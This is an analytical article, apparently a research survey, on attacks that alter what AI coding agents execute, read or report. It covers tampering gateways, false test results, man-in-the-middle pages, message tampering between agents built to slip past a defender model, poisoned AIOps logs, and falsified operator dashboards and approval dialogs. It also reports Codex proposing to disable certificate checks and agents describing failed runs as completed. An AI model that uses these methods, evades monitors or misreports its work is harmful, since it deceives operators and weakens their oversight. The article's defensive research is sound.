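Luo and colleagues claim that no developer-facing signal reveals the change. They list the public tests, the agent's own report, the execution trace and the diff as signals, and they mark the diff as "clean" in the altered run. But the diff contains the altered line, so anyone who opened the Django patch and knew what that return statement did could have seen the hole. In their discussion of limits, Luo and colleagues concede that a monitor that inspects the edit can flag some of the alterations if it is tuned for each repository.

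The claim is right about signals that reduce a patch to a verdict, such as a green tick or a success message, but it is unproven for a person who reads the code. The experiments had no human subjects, so nobody measured how often a reviewer would catch the altered line. The condition view(r′) ≈ view(r) rests on the researchers' judgment of what a developer would find normal.

Passing tests are weak evidence of security even when nobody has tampered with anything. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports results on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks with separate tests for function and security. The coding agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests 93.01% of the time but the security tests only 28.49% of the time. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that added a length check but kept the dangerous shell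 command it was meant to address. The patch passed because the available tests used only harmless inputs, a gap that a malicious gateway can also exploit.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. They ran Semgrep, a code scanner, before and after each change and found that 104 introduced at least one new alert. Their counts by agent imply that 51 of the 354 merged changes had an alert (14%), compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). Reviewers' decisions to merge or reject a change therefore had little relation to whether the scanner flagged it. Some alerts may have been false alarms, and over a third concerned slow regular expressions, which a maintainer might reasonably ignore.

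*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which draws on the same collection of agent-written changes, found that projects merged security-related changes less often and took longer over them, which it attributes to closer human scrutiny. This scrutiny may well catch some altered lines. But longer reviews are only indirect evidence of better ones, and the merged alerts suggest that a careful process still lets many visible flaws through.

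The operator in the running example never opened the diff. She saw a summary and a button, and the claim holds for her without qualification.

### Why better alignment doesn't stop the change

Alignment training shapes what a model writes, for example by teaching it to refuse a request for a vulnerability or ignore a hostile instruction in a web page. In these experiments, the gateway changes c after the model has written a correct c, and c′ runs before the model sees any result. A perfectly aligned model would have written the same correct input check, and the gateway would still have weakened it. Filters at the provider have the same limitation because they inspect only c.

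Luo and colleagues tested altered replies outside coding on the Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated agent tasks that each include an attack. The altered replies redirected the agent on 89.1% of tasks. Prompt injection succeeded on 42.6% when placed in the user's request and on 28.1% when placed in a tool's output.

They describe the first figure as "far above" the second in their introduction, but they caution in the results section that the two are not directly comparable. Prompt injection has to persuade an aligned model, whereas altering the reply skips that step. An attacker who can rewrite commands also starts with much more power than one who can only plant text for a model to read. The gap between the figures therefore shows that defences against persuasion don't protect the reply after it leaves the model. It doesn't show which attack is more dangerous, because that would depend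 on how many attackers can get into each position.

The choice of model made some difference: altered replies redirected Claude Opus 4.6 on 61.9% of tasks and the other four models on 94% to 99%. One possible reason is that an agent works in a loop, so the model sees the result of the altered action in the next request and can object or change course. That would limit later damage but would not undo the first action, and the model's objection would also have to pass through the same gateway.

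### Four levels of injection in coding agents

Luo and colleagues mostly made changes that left the code working. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026) tests a wider range of changes, including openly malicious commands, on four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

The researchers built a test gateway called SIDEL that first records an untampered session, including every reply from the provider. It then replays those replies to the agent but alters one, at a randomly chosen turn. Because the rest of the session is fixed, any difference in the agent's actions should come from the alteration and not from the model's usual variation.

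They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, with 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and compromising the software supply chain. Most (277) were shell commands, and the others created or edited files. The gateway could deliver each one at four levels of subtlety:

1. It throws away the model's reply and sends only the malicious call.
2. It keeps the reply and adds the malicious call at the end, so the prose doesn't account for it.
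3. It inserts the call and changes the prose to agree with it.
4. It regenerates the whole reply, so that prose and call fit together throughout.

Each of the 400 calls ran once on each of three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. The agent software refused to execute 0% of the malicious calls for all four agents at all four levels.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, since the researchers had set the agents to run everything without asking. The stricter settings are a better test. Claude Code has a planning mode that is supposed to read files without changing anything, but this restriction exists only in the instructions to the model, so the software still executed an injected call. Other settings ask a model to review each action first, but that request also goes through the gateway. The rate was again 0% in every mode tested. The researchers left out Claude Code's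 default mode, in which a person approves commands, to exclude human decisions, so we don't know whether a person would have stopped these calls.

In a separate comparison at the first level, the injection had little effect on the agents' main task. Success rates fell by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Someone who checked only whether the bug was fixed would usually have noticed nothing unusual.

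Two added defences helped somewhat. The simpler one, an allowlist, permits a call only if every web domain and package name in it is approved. It blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on the level. A separate reviewing model, which the researchers contacted directly rather than through the gateway, blocked 39% to 64%, but it also blocked harmless calls. With Kimi-2.7 Code as the reviewer, more than half of the calls it blocked at the third and fourth levels were harmless. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that share was between 9% and 14%.

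Neither defence would have protected the payment service. The altered input check contains no domain or package name, so the allowlist would not catch it. Edits to existing files never triggered the reviewer in these experiments.

The study describes the injections as difficult to detect, but it also had no human reviewers, and many of its commands would have been easy to notice. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code, when an injected command downloaded a script from a remote server and ran it. The command had nothing to do with the bug and appeared in the session's record. The study therefore gives strong evidence for the first half of Luo and colleagues' condition, that the executed action differs from the model's, but little for the second half. The exact rates for the two defences may not carry over to other projects, because the study used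 only three tasks and the researchers wrote the injections themselves.

### Calls that change without an attacker

Ordinary software faults can also make the executed action differ from the one the model requested, and this is common on some machines. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, collected 47,828 shell calls from six developers' working sessions on Windows. They replayed the calls through the same layers of software, with a harmless program in place of the one that would have run the command, and recorded what that program received.

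In Claude Code's sessions, 12.0% of at-risk calls arrived as a different command. Calls counted as at risk if they had embedded blocks of text, doubled backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. The usual cause was a layer between the agent software and the shell that merged pairs of backslashes. Where this happened, 80.7% of the calls ran the wrong action without any reported error. The problem depends heavily on how the agent software starts the shell. On Linux, all 161,214 commands in one set of Codex sessions arrived intact.

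The agents' reports and the transcripts were both poor guides to these faults. On a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from the changes they had observed, agents described 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. Human annotators, checking against other evidence, traced 56 of 102 failures to the path between the model and the program. A language model that judged the same failures from the transcripts attributed 97 of them to the agent's model and got none of the 56 right.

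Faults like these are another innocent explanation for a suspicious command, alongside the routine changes that gateways make. Protection on links 1 and 2 can't prevent them, because c reached the agent software exactly as the model wrote it and changed on the developer's own machine, after the point where the software could have checked a signature.

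## False tool results and altered messages between agents

An attacker can also change what the model reads rather than what it does. If a tool result, a web page or another agent's message is false, the model can reason correctly from it and honestly report a false conclusion to the operator.

### A failed test reported as a pass

Suppose one of the payment service's 212 tests sends a dangerous input, and the model's first patch doesn't reject it. An attacker controls a proxy on link 3, between the agent software and the test runner.

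1. The agent software asks the test runner to run the tests, and the attacker lets the request through.
2. The test runner returns "211 passed, 1 failed", with the name of the failed test.
3. The attacker replaces this result with "212 tests passed".
4. The agent software adds the false result to the conversation and sends it to the model over links 1 and 2.
5. The model has no reason to revise the patch, so it replies that the fix is complete and all the tests pass.
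6. The agent software sends the log collector the result it received, and the dashboard shows "library updated, tests passed, merge?"
7. The operator approves, and the faulty check goes live.

The attack is complete after step 3. Perfect protection on links 1, 2, 5 and 6 would only deliver the false result intact. Better alignment wouldn't help either, because an honest model reports the result it received. If the operator runs the tests again by another route, however, she will see the failure. That wouldn't work if the attacker had rewritten the tool call instead, because the tests really would pass.

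The attacker's position determines which records are false. With the proxy on link 3, the agent software's transcript is wrong, but the test runner's report to the log collector still shows the failure. A malicious gateway could instead change the result on its way to the model. The transcript on the developer's machine would then show one failed test, followed by a reply from the model that everything passed. An investigator reading it would probably conclude that the model had lied.

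A false result can also remain in an agent's memory after the task ends. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trace how agent software carries errors from one step into later ones, and cite tests of systems that condense an agent's notes for long-term memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the condensed note kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how the claim could be used. A note such as "the new input check passes all tests" could therefore reach later tasks with no sign that it rests on one unverified message.

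*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries according to how often they have worked before. An attacker falsely reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins recommending the malicious one to other users.

Agent software can partly defend against false results by tying each result to the tool call that requested it. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a single line planted in a tool's output defeated a check that accepted any statement of origin in that output. Tying results to calls fixed this. It wouldn't protect the payment service, because the attacker on link 3 is answering a genuine call.

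### False web pages for a coding agent

Agents also read web pages, which an attacker on the local network can replace. Nußer (2026) demonstrated this on Codex in *Man-in-the-middle attacks on AI agents in practice*, written for a security consultancy. He gave Codex permissive settings, such as full access to the network and the machine, so that it could run commands without a person approving each one.

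Nußer's machine let traffic to OpenAI through, so the model worked normally. The machine answered every other web request with a page of false setup instructions. When he asked Codex for the weather in Garching, it fetched the false page, then downloaded and ran his script, which gave him a remote command line on the victim's machine. The script also switched off the redirection, so Codex could finish its task.

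Nußer had no valid TLS certificate for the sites he was imitating, so a browser would have shown a warning, but Codex made the request with certificate checking turned off. In a second test, he replaced GitHub, the code-hosting site, with a copy that added a backdoor to every project. Codex correctly attributed the bad certificate to a man-in-the-middle attack but still proposed turning off certificate checking. It responded similarly when a server it had to log into didn't match the identity on record.

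OpenAI reproduced the problem. Codex now looks up the weather through OpenAI's own search tool, but Nußer reports that it still tends to ignore invalid certificates when it downloads files from the command line. He gives no number of attempts, so his account doesn't show how often this happens. A stricter configuration might have stopped the script from running. An owner who wants to rely on TLS for an agent's web traffic still has to enforce certificate checks where the agent's commands can't disable them.

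### Agent-in-the-Middle

On link 4, the false input is a message from another agent. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, February 2025) tested this with an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker intercepts the messages sent to one agent, the victim, and can send it instructions. The attacker knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use, and can't interfere with the other agents, their tools or the messages between them.

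The attacker uses a language model of his own to write the instructions. At exchange t it produces

I(t) = A(I(t−1), M(t), G)

where A is the attacker's model, I(t−1) is its previous instruction, M(t) is the set of messages it has just intercepted, and G is the goal. The model can therefore see how well its last attempt worked and adjust the next one.

He and colleagues built groups of agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and connected them in four ways:

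- In a chain, each of three agents passes its work to the next.
- In a tree, two pairs of agents discuss the task and report to two parents, who settle the answer.
- In a complete structure, three agents all talk to each other, and a separate model judges the discussion.
- In a random structure, four agents get new connections for each task.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o. A denial-of-service attack succeeded if the group refused to do the task, and a targeted attack succeeded if the final output contained a particular change. On multiple-choice questions, the change was a shifted answer letter. On programming tasks, it was an extra function, named as a safety check, that scanned the names of the user's files.

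Denial of service worked in 64% to 99% of tasks, depending on the framework, structure and subject. The targeted attack worked in 73% to 99% of programming tasks, probably because an extra function doesn't interfere with the code that the other agents are checking. It was harder to get wrong answers accepted. On biology questions in AutoGen, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time in the chain, 43.9% in the complete structure and 40.7% in the tree. An agent in a chain has only one source of information, whereas in a discussion other agents can object.

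That resistance depended on which agent the attacker could reach. In the complete structure, intercepting messages to the third speaker instead of the second raised the attack's success rate from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of a child raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. Discussion protected the group mainly when it continued after the false message arrived. The Camel results don't show whether the tree or the complete structure is safer, because two of the paper's tables report the same two figures but swap which structure each belongs to.

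He and colleagues also attacked two ready-made groups of software-writing agents. MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, produced the harmful function in 76% to 100% of tasks. ChatDev produced it in 45% to 69% of tasks when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never when it was the chief executive or the chief product officer. He and colleagues attribute the zeros to ChatDev's design, which fixes the goal and expected output of every phase, so an agent in a planning phase has no opportunity to add code. The zeros are useful evidence for narrow message formats. They also contradict the paper's claim that success exceeded 40% "in all cases", as does a test with less persuasive wording, in which success fell to 13.6%.

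The attacker wins by persuasion, but his text enters in transit, so an integrity check would stop it. The experiment included none.

### Small changes over several rounds

Persuasive instructions are easy to notice, but *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) describes an attack called MAST that makes smaller changes over several rounds. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and can watch the group for a long time, but can't alter the agents themselves. A separate language model, the tamper defender, checks whether each message fits its sender, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether anything in it looks malicious.

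The attacker tries to make the group's result as bad as possible while every altered message m′ passes inspection:

maximise Φ(honest run) − Φ(altered run), subject to f(m′) = 0

Φ measures how well the group did its task, and f is 1 if the defender flags a message and 0 otherwise. Yan and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to plan the changes. A search procedure tried many sequences of changes on simulated groups, and the model learned from pairs of better and worse choices. Each altered message had to stay close to the original on two numerical measures of similarity.

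In one example, an attacker made two slight changes to the quantities in a physics discussion between agents, then stopped to avoid detection. The agents carried the errors forward and agreed on a wrong answer.

With the agents and defender running on Llama-3.1-70B, MAST succeeded in 72% to 95% of tasks, and its stealth score, based on the defender's checks, was 68% to 83%. Yan and colleagues also reran Agent-in-the-Middle under the same conditions, so their study is a partial replication by another team. The table gives average success rates by structure for attacks aimed at a particular wrong output. The original figures are for AutoGen and weight four sets of tasks equally, while the other figures cover six sets.

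| Structure | Agent-in-the-Middle, original | Agent-in-the-Middle, rerun by Yan and colleagues | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.2% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Complete (all agents talk to each other) | 70.9% | 66.6% | 80.3% |
| Tree | 66.8% | 60.5% | 85.3% |

The rerun supports the original finding that chains are weakest and trees strongest against a persuasive attacker. Against MAST, however, trees do worst. The differences are small, but they show that an owner can't make a group of agents safe by rearranging it. The defender was much better at noticing Agent-in-the-Middle, whose targeted version had stealth scores of only 30% to 49%.

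The scoring favours MAST, which chooses its own goal for each task and succeeds if that goal appears in the output, whereas Agent-in-the-Middle has to reach a fixed goal. Success and stealth are also scored separately, so the scores don't show how many attacks achieved both. The main results don't include the defender's rate of false alarms on honest messages, which is needed to judge how useful the defender would be in practice.

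MAST succeeded somewhat less often against stronger models, with rates between 63% and 86% when the agents ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yan and colleagues call the drops marginal, but the largest was 18 percentage points. All of these models have since been superseded, so neither set of scores predicts how often the same attacks would work on the agents of late 2026.

The attacker's position may also be less common than either study implies. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages inside a program or between programs on one machine, with no network link to intercept. Their attack applies to agents spread across several machines. A gateway could also reach agents on a single machine, because their messages also cross links 1 and 2.

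Yan and colleagues recommend signed messages, stricter formats and confirmation by several agents before an important action, but didn't test these defenses against MAST. A signature should stop any change in transit, however subtle, as it did in *Signed but Not Safe*.

Another approach is to judge the content of each message. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents are vulnerable because they treat all incoming messages alike. The proposed system reads a model's internal attention patterns, which show how strongly it weighs each part of its input, and estimates whether a message is inaccurate, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. It blocks any message that scores too high on one of these faults. This could catch a crude attempt at persuasion, but it would probably miss the false result "212 tests passed", because that message is clear,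 relevant and consistent with a competent patch, and the model has no independent way to know that it is inaccurate.

### Telemetry that outsiders can write

An attacker can sometimes plant a false input without intercepting messages between components. Companies now use AI agents to read telemetry (the logs, measurements and request histories that a running system produces), find the causes of faults, and propose or carry out repairs, a practice called AIOps. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that an outsider can mislead these agents through an application's public website.

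Their attack works because good error logs record the input that caused the error. In one example, the attacker sends a request with a message in place of a username. The message blames the site's errors on outdated encryption support and recommends installing software from a new source. The application finds no such user, rejects the request and logs the message. A burst of these errors triggers an alert, and the agent that investigates finds the attacker's diagnosis in the log.

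The agent in this example adopted the diagnosis and recommended the attacker's repair. It also looked up the exact version of the web server and added that to its report, although the planted sentence hadn't mentioned the version. Pasquini and colleagues saw this often, and warn that such correct details about the operator's system make a false diagnosis more credible to a human reviewer.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three test applications, using two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, weaken a security setting, or downgrade a program to a vulnerable version. On average, the agent proposed or carried out the repair the attacker wanted 90% of the time. (A breakdown of the failures lists 20, which would make the rate 89%.) The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Both models are now old,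 and the lower rate with GPT-4.1 suggests that newer models would resist better, but the researchers didn't test any.

Downgrades worked best, at 93%, probably because returning to an earlier version is a common repair. For the payment service, the equivalent would be a log entry that attributes a burst of errors to version 4.2 of the library and recommends returning to 4.1. The operator could then approve removing a fix they had approved earlier that day.

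A trial counted as a success if a language model acting as judge decided that the agent's recommendation matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors. They didn't show the recommendations to human operators, so the trials don't measure how many a person would have rejected.

Ordinary prompt injection failed completely in the same setting. The researchers tried ten standard phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and the agent often identified them as an attack. The false diagnosis offers an easy answer to the question the agent is already working on, without giving any such order, which also makes it hard for filters to recognise. Two commercial-grade detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, missed every planted diagnosis, and an academic detector caught 15%.

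Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) classes this as an attack on the integrity of inputs. The attacker is an ordinary visitor to the website, and the false sentence is already in the log entry when the application first writes it, so this isn't tampering in transit. Encrypting link 5 would protect the entry, including the false sentence, on its way to the log collector, and a signature would correctly show that the application produced it.

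Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, find the same weakness in security investigations. Cloud providers record file names and browser descriptions exactly as visitors supply them, so an intruder can write text that an AI investigator will read. The AI may then pass invented evidence to a human analyst, who may trust it because the system is usually right. The risk is greater with decoys, which companies set up so that intruders will touch them. They specify a way to separate the provider's own fields from the visitor's, but say their prototype doesn't yet implement most of it.

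### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues observed that an agent seldom needs to know exactly what a visitor typed, and they built a defence, AIOpsShield, on that basis. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every input it can find on the website, searches the telemetry for the markers, and writes a template for each entry that contains one. When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that 50 errors came from one user.

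When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the attack and the defence use the same program to find the website's inputs, so both would miss any input that the program overlooks. The researchers acknowledge that the defence could also fail on telemetry with no regular structure, and that it can't stop an attacker who has compromised one of the agent's tools. The false test result on link 3 would pass through the defence unchanged, because no visitor typed it.

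AIOpsShield seems to make the agent only slightly less useful. On 12 fault-finding tasks, each repeated three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any loss. The tasks also involved faults such as a wrong port number, where a visitor's input doesn't matter. An agent looking for a strange input that crashes the payment service would need the text that AIOpsShield removes.

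*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes telemetry that records state changes in fixed formats and keeps free text separate, behind references that the agent doesn't read as prose. No prompt injection succeeded in 50 attempts on each configuration, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and an attacker may make many attempts.

AIOpsShield cleans only the agent's copy of the telemetry, so that people can still inspect the original. An operator who opens the raw log during an incident will find the attacker's explanation in an entry that her company's software wrote.

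## When the operator's screen does not match what happened

An attacker who controls link 6, between the log store and the screen, can leave the log accurate and falsify only what the operator reads. Operators at power stations and water companies also supervise machinery they can't see directly, so those industries have the same problem and have had it for longer than AI companies.

### Manipulation, denial and loss of view

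MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the CVE records, also publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its entries on industrial control systems distinguish manipulation of view, denial of view and loss of view.

In MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an attacker changes the information reported to operators or controllers, which may then be very different from the real state of the process. Suppose a week after the security fix, a maintenance agent rolls the payment service back to version 4.1 to clear an unrelated fault. The log store records this, but an attacker on link 6 alters the message, so the dashboard still shows 4.2.

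MITRE ATT&CK's *Denial of View* (2020) describes a temporary loss of view in which operators stop receiving status messages until the interference ends. Here the attacker would drop every message on link 6 for the ten minutes the agent takes to reinstall version 4.1, and the dashboard would stop updating until messages resumed.

Loss of view lasts until someone works on the equipment by hand, for example by restarting it. A later update to MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020) records that in 2026 an attacker changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers at US water utilities, leaving the utilities unable to monitor equipment such as water towers. An attacker who wiped the log store of an AI deployment would cause the same loss of view, and engineers would have to log into each machine to find out what the agents were doing.

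Manipulation is usually the most dangerous of these because the operator has no reason to investigate. MITRE ATT&CK also warns that operators with a manipulated view may issue commands that lead to serious failures. For example, if the dashboard falsely attributed a burst of errors to version 4.2, she might order a rollback to 4.1.

An operator who loses her view can switch to other sources of information if she notices the loss. But a dashboard that shows only alerts looks the same when an attacker drops an alert as when nothing is wrong, so denial of view has the same effect as manipulation. Showing the age of the latest message would help her distinguish the two situations.

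MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Manipulation of View* (2025) states only that no standard detection method exists. The catalogue recommends defences including message authentication, using digital signatures or similar codes, and an out-of-band channel, which is a second route for the same information. It advises building that second route from different technology, so that one fault or break-in doesn't disable both.

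### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known attack on an operator's view is Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed the attack from the code and what was known of the plant. Natanz used an old, unreliable type of centrifuge, so it had a protection system that shut off failing machines with valves and released excess gas pressure. The earliest known version of Stuxnet attacked this system.

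1. The malicious code installed itself on an industrial controller, between the plant's own control program and the sensors and valves. At first it passed every signal through unchanged.
2. It monitored the plant until a specific combination of conditions occurred.
3. It recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds.
4. It replayed those 21 seconds in a loop to the control program, which passed them on to the control-room screens and the alarm software.
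5. It closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and the pressure rose. The control program kept running, but it received only the recorded readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec examined the same version separately in *Stuxnet 0.5*. They also found that the code replayed 21 sets of readings, taken one second apart, during the attack. The code could wait about two hours for the pressure to change. In its final phase, it spent almost seven minutes blocking every attempt to change the equipment's settings, so an operator who had noticed the attack couldn't have intervened through the controller.

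The replayed readings were genuine but old. The same failure occurs when yesterday's "212 tests passed" arrives in place of today's result. An operator might expose such a loop by making a small adjustment and checking whether the readings change.

Langner stresses that the manipulation took place on the controllers, not in the display software. Someone inspecting the control-room computers for altered screens could have found nothing wrong, because the screens correctly displayed what they received. The alarms would have stayed silent for the same reason.

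Stuxnet's later and more famous attack, on the speed of the centrifuges, didn't use the recording. Langner says the belief that it did is the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The later code suspended the control program while it changed the speed. In one run it raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. In the next, about a month later, it slowed the centrifuges to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes.

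If any screen was showing the speeds, it would have kept the last values from before the attack, because the suspended program no longer updated them. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so a frozen number would have looked right. Dashboards for AI systems also display many values that rarely change, such as a library version or a model name. An attacker can falsify these by stopping the updates, without writing a convincing replacement.

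Both analyses show what the code was built to do, but neither includes an account from the control room. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the first attack succeeded. Langner notes that nobody knows how many controllers were infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. Stuxnet is therefore strong evidence that someone built a replay attack against operators, but not that the operators believed what they saw.

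### What an AI operator can check

Much of Stuxnet's method would work in an AI deployment. A compromised log collector, for example, sits between the agents and the dashboard, just as the malicious code sat between the sensors and the control program. It could record an hour of normal activity and replay it while an agent did something else. Automatic alerts based on the replayed entries would not trigger.

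The main difference is that an industrial process has physical effects outside its control system. Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Broken centrifuges also need replacing, whatever the screen shows. Physical readings are also related to one another, so a rise in pressure should match the flow of gas in and out.

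An operator can't hear an agent reinstall an old library. The signs of what it did are reports from other programs, which may all reach the operator through the same log collector. The operator also has no physical reason to doubt "212 tests passed", which is as plausible as "211 passed, 1 failed".

Many software checks are easy to repeat. The operator can run the tests again on another machine, or log into the payment server and compare the library's hash with the published one. Wu and colleagues compared a gateway's token count with an independent reading, the account balance. Such checks have to bypass the component being checked. If the operator asks the coding agent which version is installed, her question and the answer both pass through the gateway she is trying to check.

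Timing also limits what an independent check can do. The pressure attack at Natanz lasted long enough for someone to walk into the hall and look, whereas a merge takes seconds. Checking after the merge may reveal the damage but can't prevent it.

The two cases of manipulation of view that MITRE ATT&CK lists, Stuxnet and Industroyer, are both industrial. Industroyer is malicious software that misreported the status of protective relays. The published investigations of LiteLLM and of the gateway market don't describe anyone falsifying an AI monitoring or tracing dashboard, but the investigators didn't set out to look for this, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

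There are demonstrated weaknesses, however. The LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42208 could let an attacker change the gateway's database, and any dashboard using that database would then display the altered entries. Pasquini and colleagues got false diagnoses into the reports that an AIOps agent writes for its operators, but only on test systems. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) cites work by the security company Checkmarx showing that the approval dialogs of real coding agents can misstate the action awaiting approval. The vendors classed this problem as outside their threat models.

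### Approval dialogs

An approval dialog is both a control and an observation. The operator uses it to give an instruction, but she also relies on its description of what is about to happen, usually with no other information. If that description is false, she authorises something she never considered, and the log correctly records that she approved it.

A false dialog is harder to check than a false dashboard. A dashboard mostly describes past events, which may have left traces elsewhere. A dialog describes an action that hasn't happened yet, so the operator can compare it only with the pending command.

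Weng explains that many coding agents write the description the operator sees. The operator therefore relies on the agent she supervises to report its own actions. An attacker who controls the agent can make it describe one action and attempt another. A malicious gateway could do something similar by altering both the prose and the tool call in the model's reply, so that the prose describes a harmful call as harmless.

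Weng proposes a property called Consent Integrity, which adapts the digital signature principle "what you see is what you sign". This principle requires the display to match the data that the signature covers. The signer sees only what a program displays from the file, so she could sign a contract that shows one price on her screen and a different price on the other party's.

Banks and makers of hardware wallets give the small devices that authorise payments their own screens. A secure chip sends the payment details directly to the device's screen, so malicious software on the customer's computer can't alter the details shown there.

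Weng gives two reasons why this solution doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. First, a trusted component produces the display in a hardware wallet, whereas the agent that writes the approval text may be compromised. Second, a payment is easy to decode into an amount and a recipient, but a shell command can be long, disguised, or dependent on files the operator hasn't seen.

### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

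Weng's solution is a mediator, a trusted program outside the agent that intercepts each action before it runs and writes the approval text. If A is the action and R(A) is what the operator sees, Consent Integrity requires the following.

1. Truthful rendering: the mediator produces R(A) from A itself and not from anything the agent wrote about it. For the security fix, the operator would see the commands and edits waiting to run instead of the agent's summary, "library updated".
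2. Faithfulness: R(A) includes every fact about A that matters for security, even if the command is disguised. Weng lists sending data over the network, running code downloaded from it, reading credentials, destroying data irreversibly, gaining extra privileges, and writing files outside the project.
3. Trusted path: the operator sees R(A) and gives her answer through a channel that the agent can't write to, cover up or answer for her. A separate device such as her phone would be much stronger than the terminal window in which the agent is running.
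4. Binding to execution: no other action A′ can run under the consent she gave for R(A). Weng's prototype computes a hash of the approved action and refuses to run anything with a different hash, so approval to install version 4.2 can't be used to install 4.1.

The second condition can't be fully met, since no program can work out what every other program will do. Weng therefore defines a weaker version, in which the mediator marks an action as uninspectable or high-risk if it can't classify it. The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, where a dangerous action runs without the mediator having explained the danger or reported that it couldn't inspect the action.

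Consent Integrity would help with some of the altered tool calls described earlier. If a gateway inserted a command to download and run a script, as in the SQLFluff example, the operator would see what the command does before approving it. But the mediator works on the developer's machine and intercepts only c′, the altered version. It can describe c′ accurately, but it can't show the operator that the model wrote something else.

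It would probably miss the weakened input check. That edit changes a file inside the project, sends nothing over the network and reads no credentials, so none of the facts on Weng's list applies. The operator would still need to read the code or have someone else review it.

### Silent passes and excessive prompts

Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, covers command analysis, the approval text and the binding to execution. To test its safety, he turned the entries in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, into 1,330 commands. The prototype let 10.0% of them pass silently.

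The prototype flagged the other 90.0% of commands. For 405 commands (30%), it identified a specific danger, such as a read of protected data. For 792 (60%), it reported only that it couldn't inspect the command, so an operator would know that the mediator had no explanation, but not whether the command was harmful.

All 133 silent passes used programs on the prototype's trust list, which lets programs run without approval if the mediator finds nothing wrong. Most were not very serious, since 85 wrote to temporary folders and eight were harmless operations such as creating a directory. Another 19 wrote files that would become dangerous only in a later step, where the mediator might catch them. Weng counts the remaining 21 as genuine misses.

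To measure the burden on the operator, he ran the prototype on 28,798 examples of normal use from tldr-pages, a public collection of short command guides. It marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on the trust list. It asked for approval of 95.9%, though some, such as commands that delete files, warranted it.

The prototype therefore interrupted ordinary commands slightly more often than abusive ones. It also applied its uninspectable label to a larger share of ordinary commands (87%) than abusive ones (60%). The two collections contain different programs, so this gap doesn't mean that a labelled command is more likely to be safe. Still, an operator could learn very little from the label.

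The size of the trust list controls this trade-off. Suppose a company adds its package installer to the list. Its agents can then install the patched library without interrupting anyone, but they can also install a malicious package unless the mediator detects some other danger in the command. Removing the installer from the list prevents this but adds a prompt to every routine update. Weng concludes that a mediator that only inspects actions as they arrive can be adjusted to favour one side of this trade-off but can't avoid it. Deeper analysis of what programs do while they run might make it avoidable.

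The figure of 87% probably overstates the burden on a typical project. It counts each example once across guides to 6,503 programs, many of them obscure, but a coding agent mostly uses a few common tools, which a company could add to the list. Weng had no human subjects, so it is not known how frequent prompts must be before people stop reading them. Even so, a requirement to approve almost every command is unlikely to last, since most of the coding sessions that reached Liu and colleagues' decoy gateways were already running without one.

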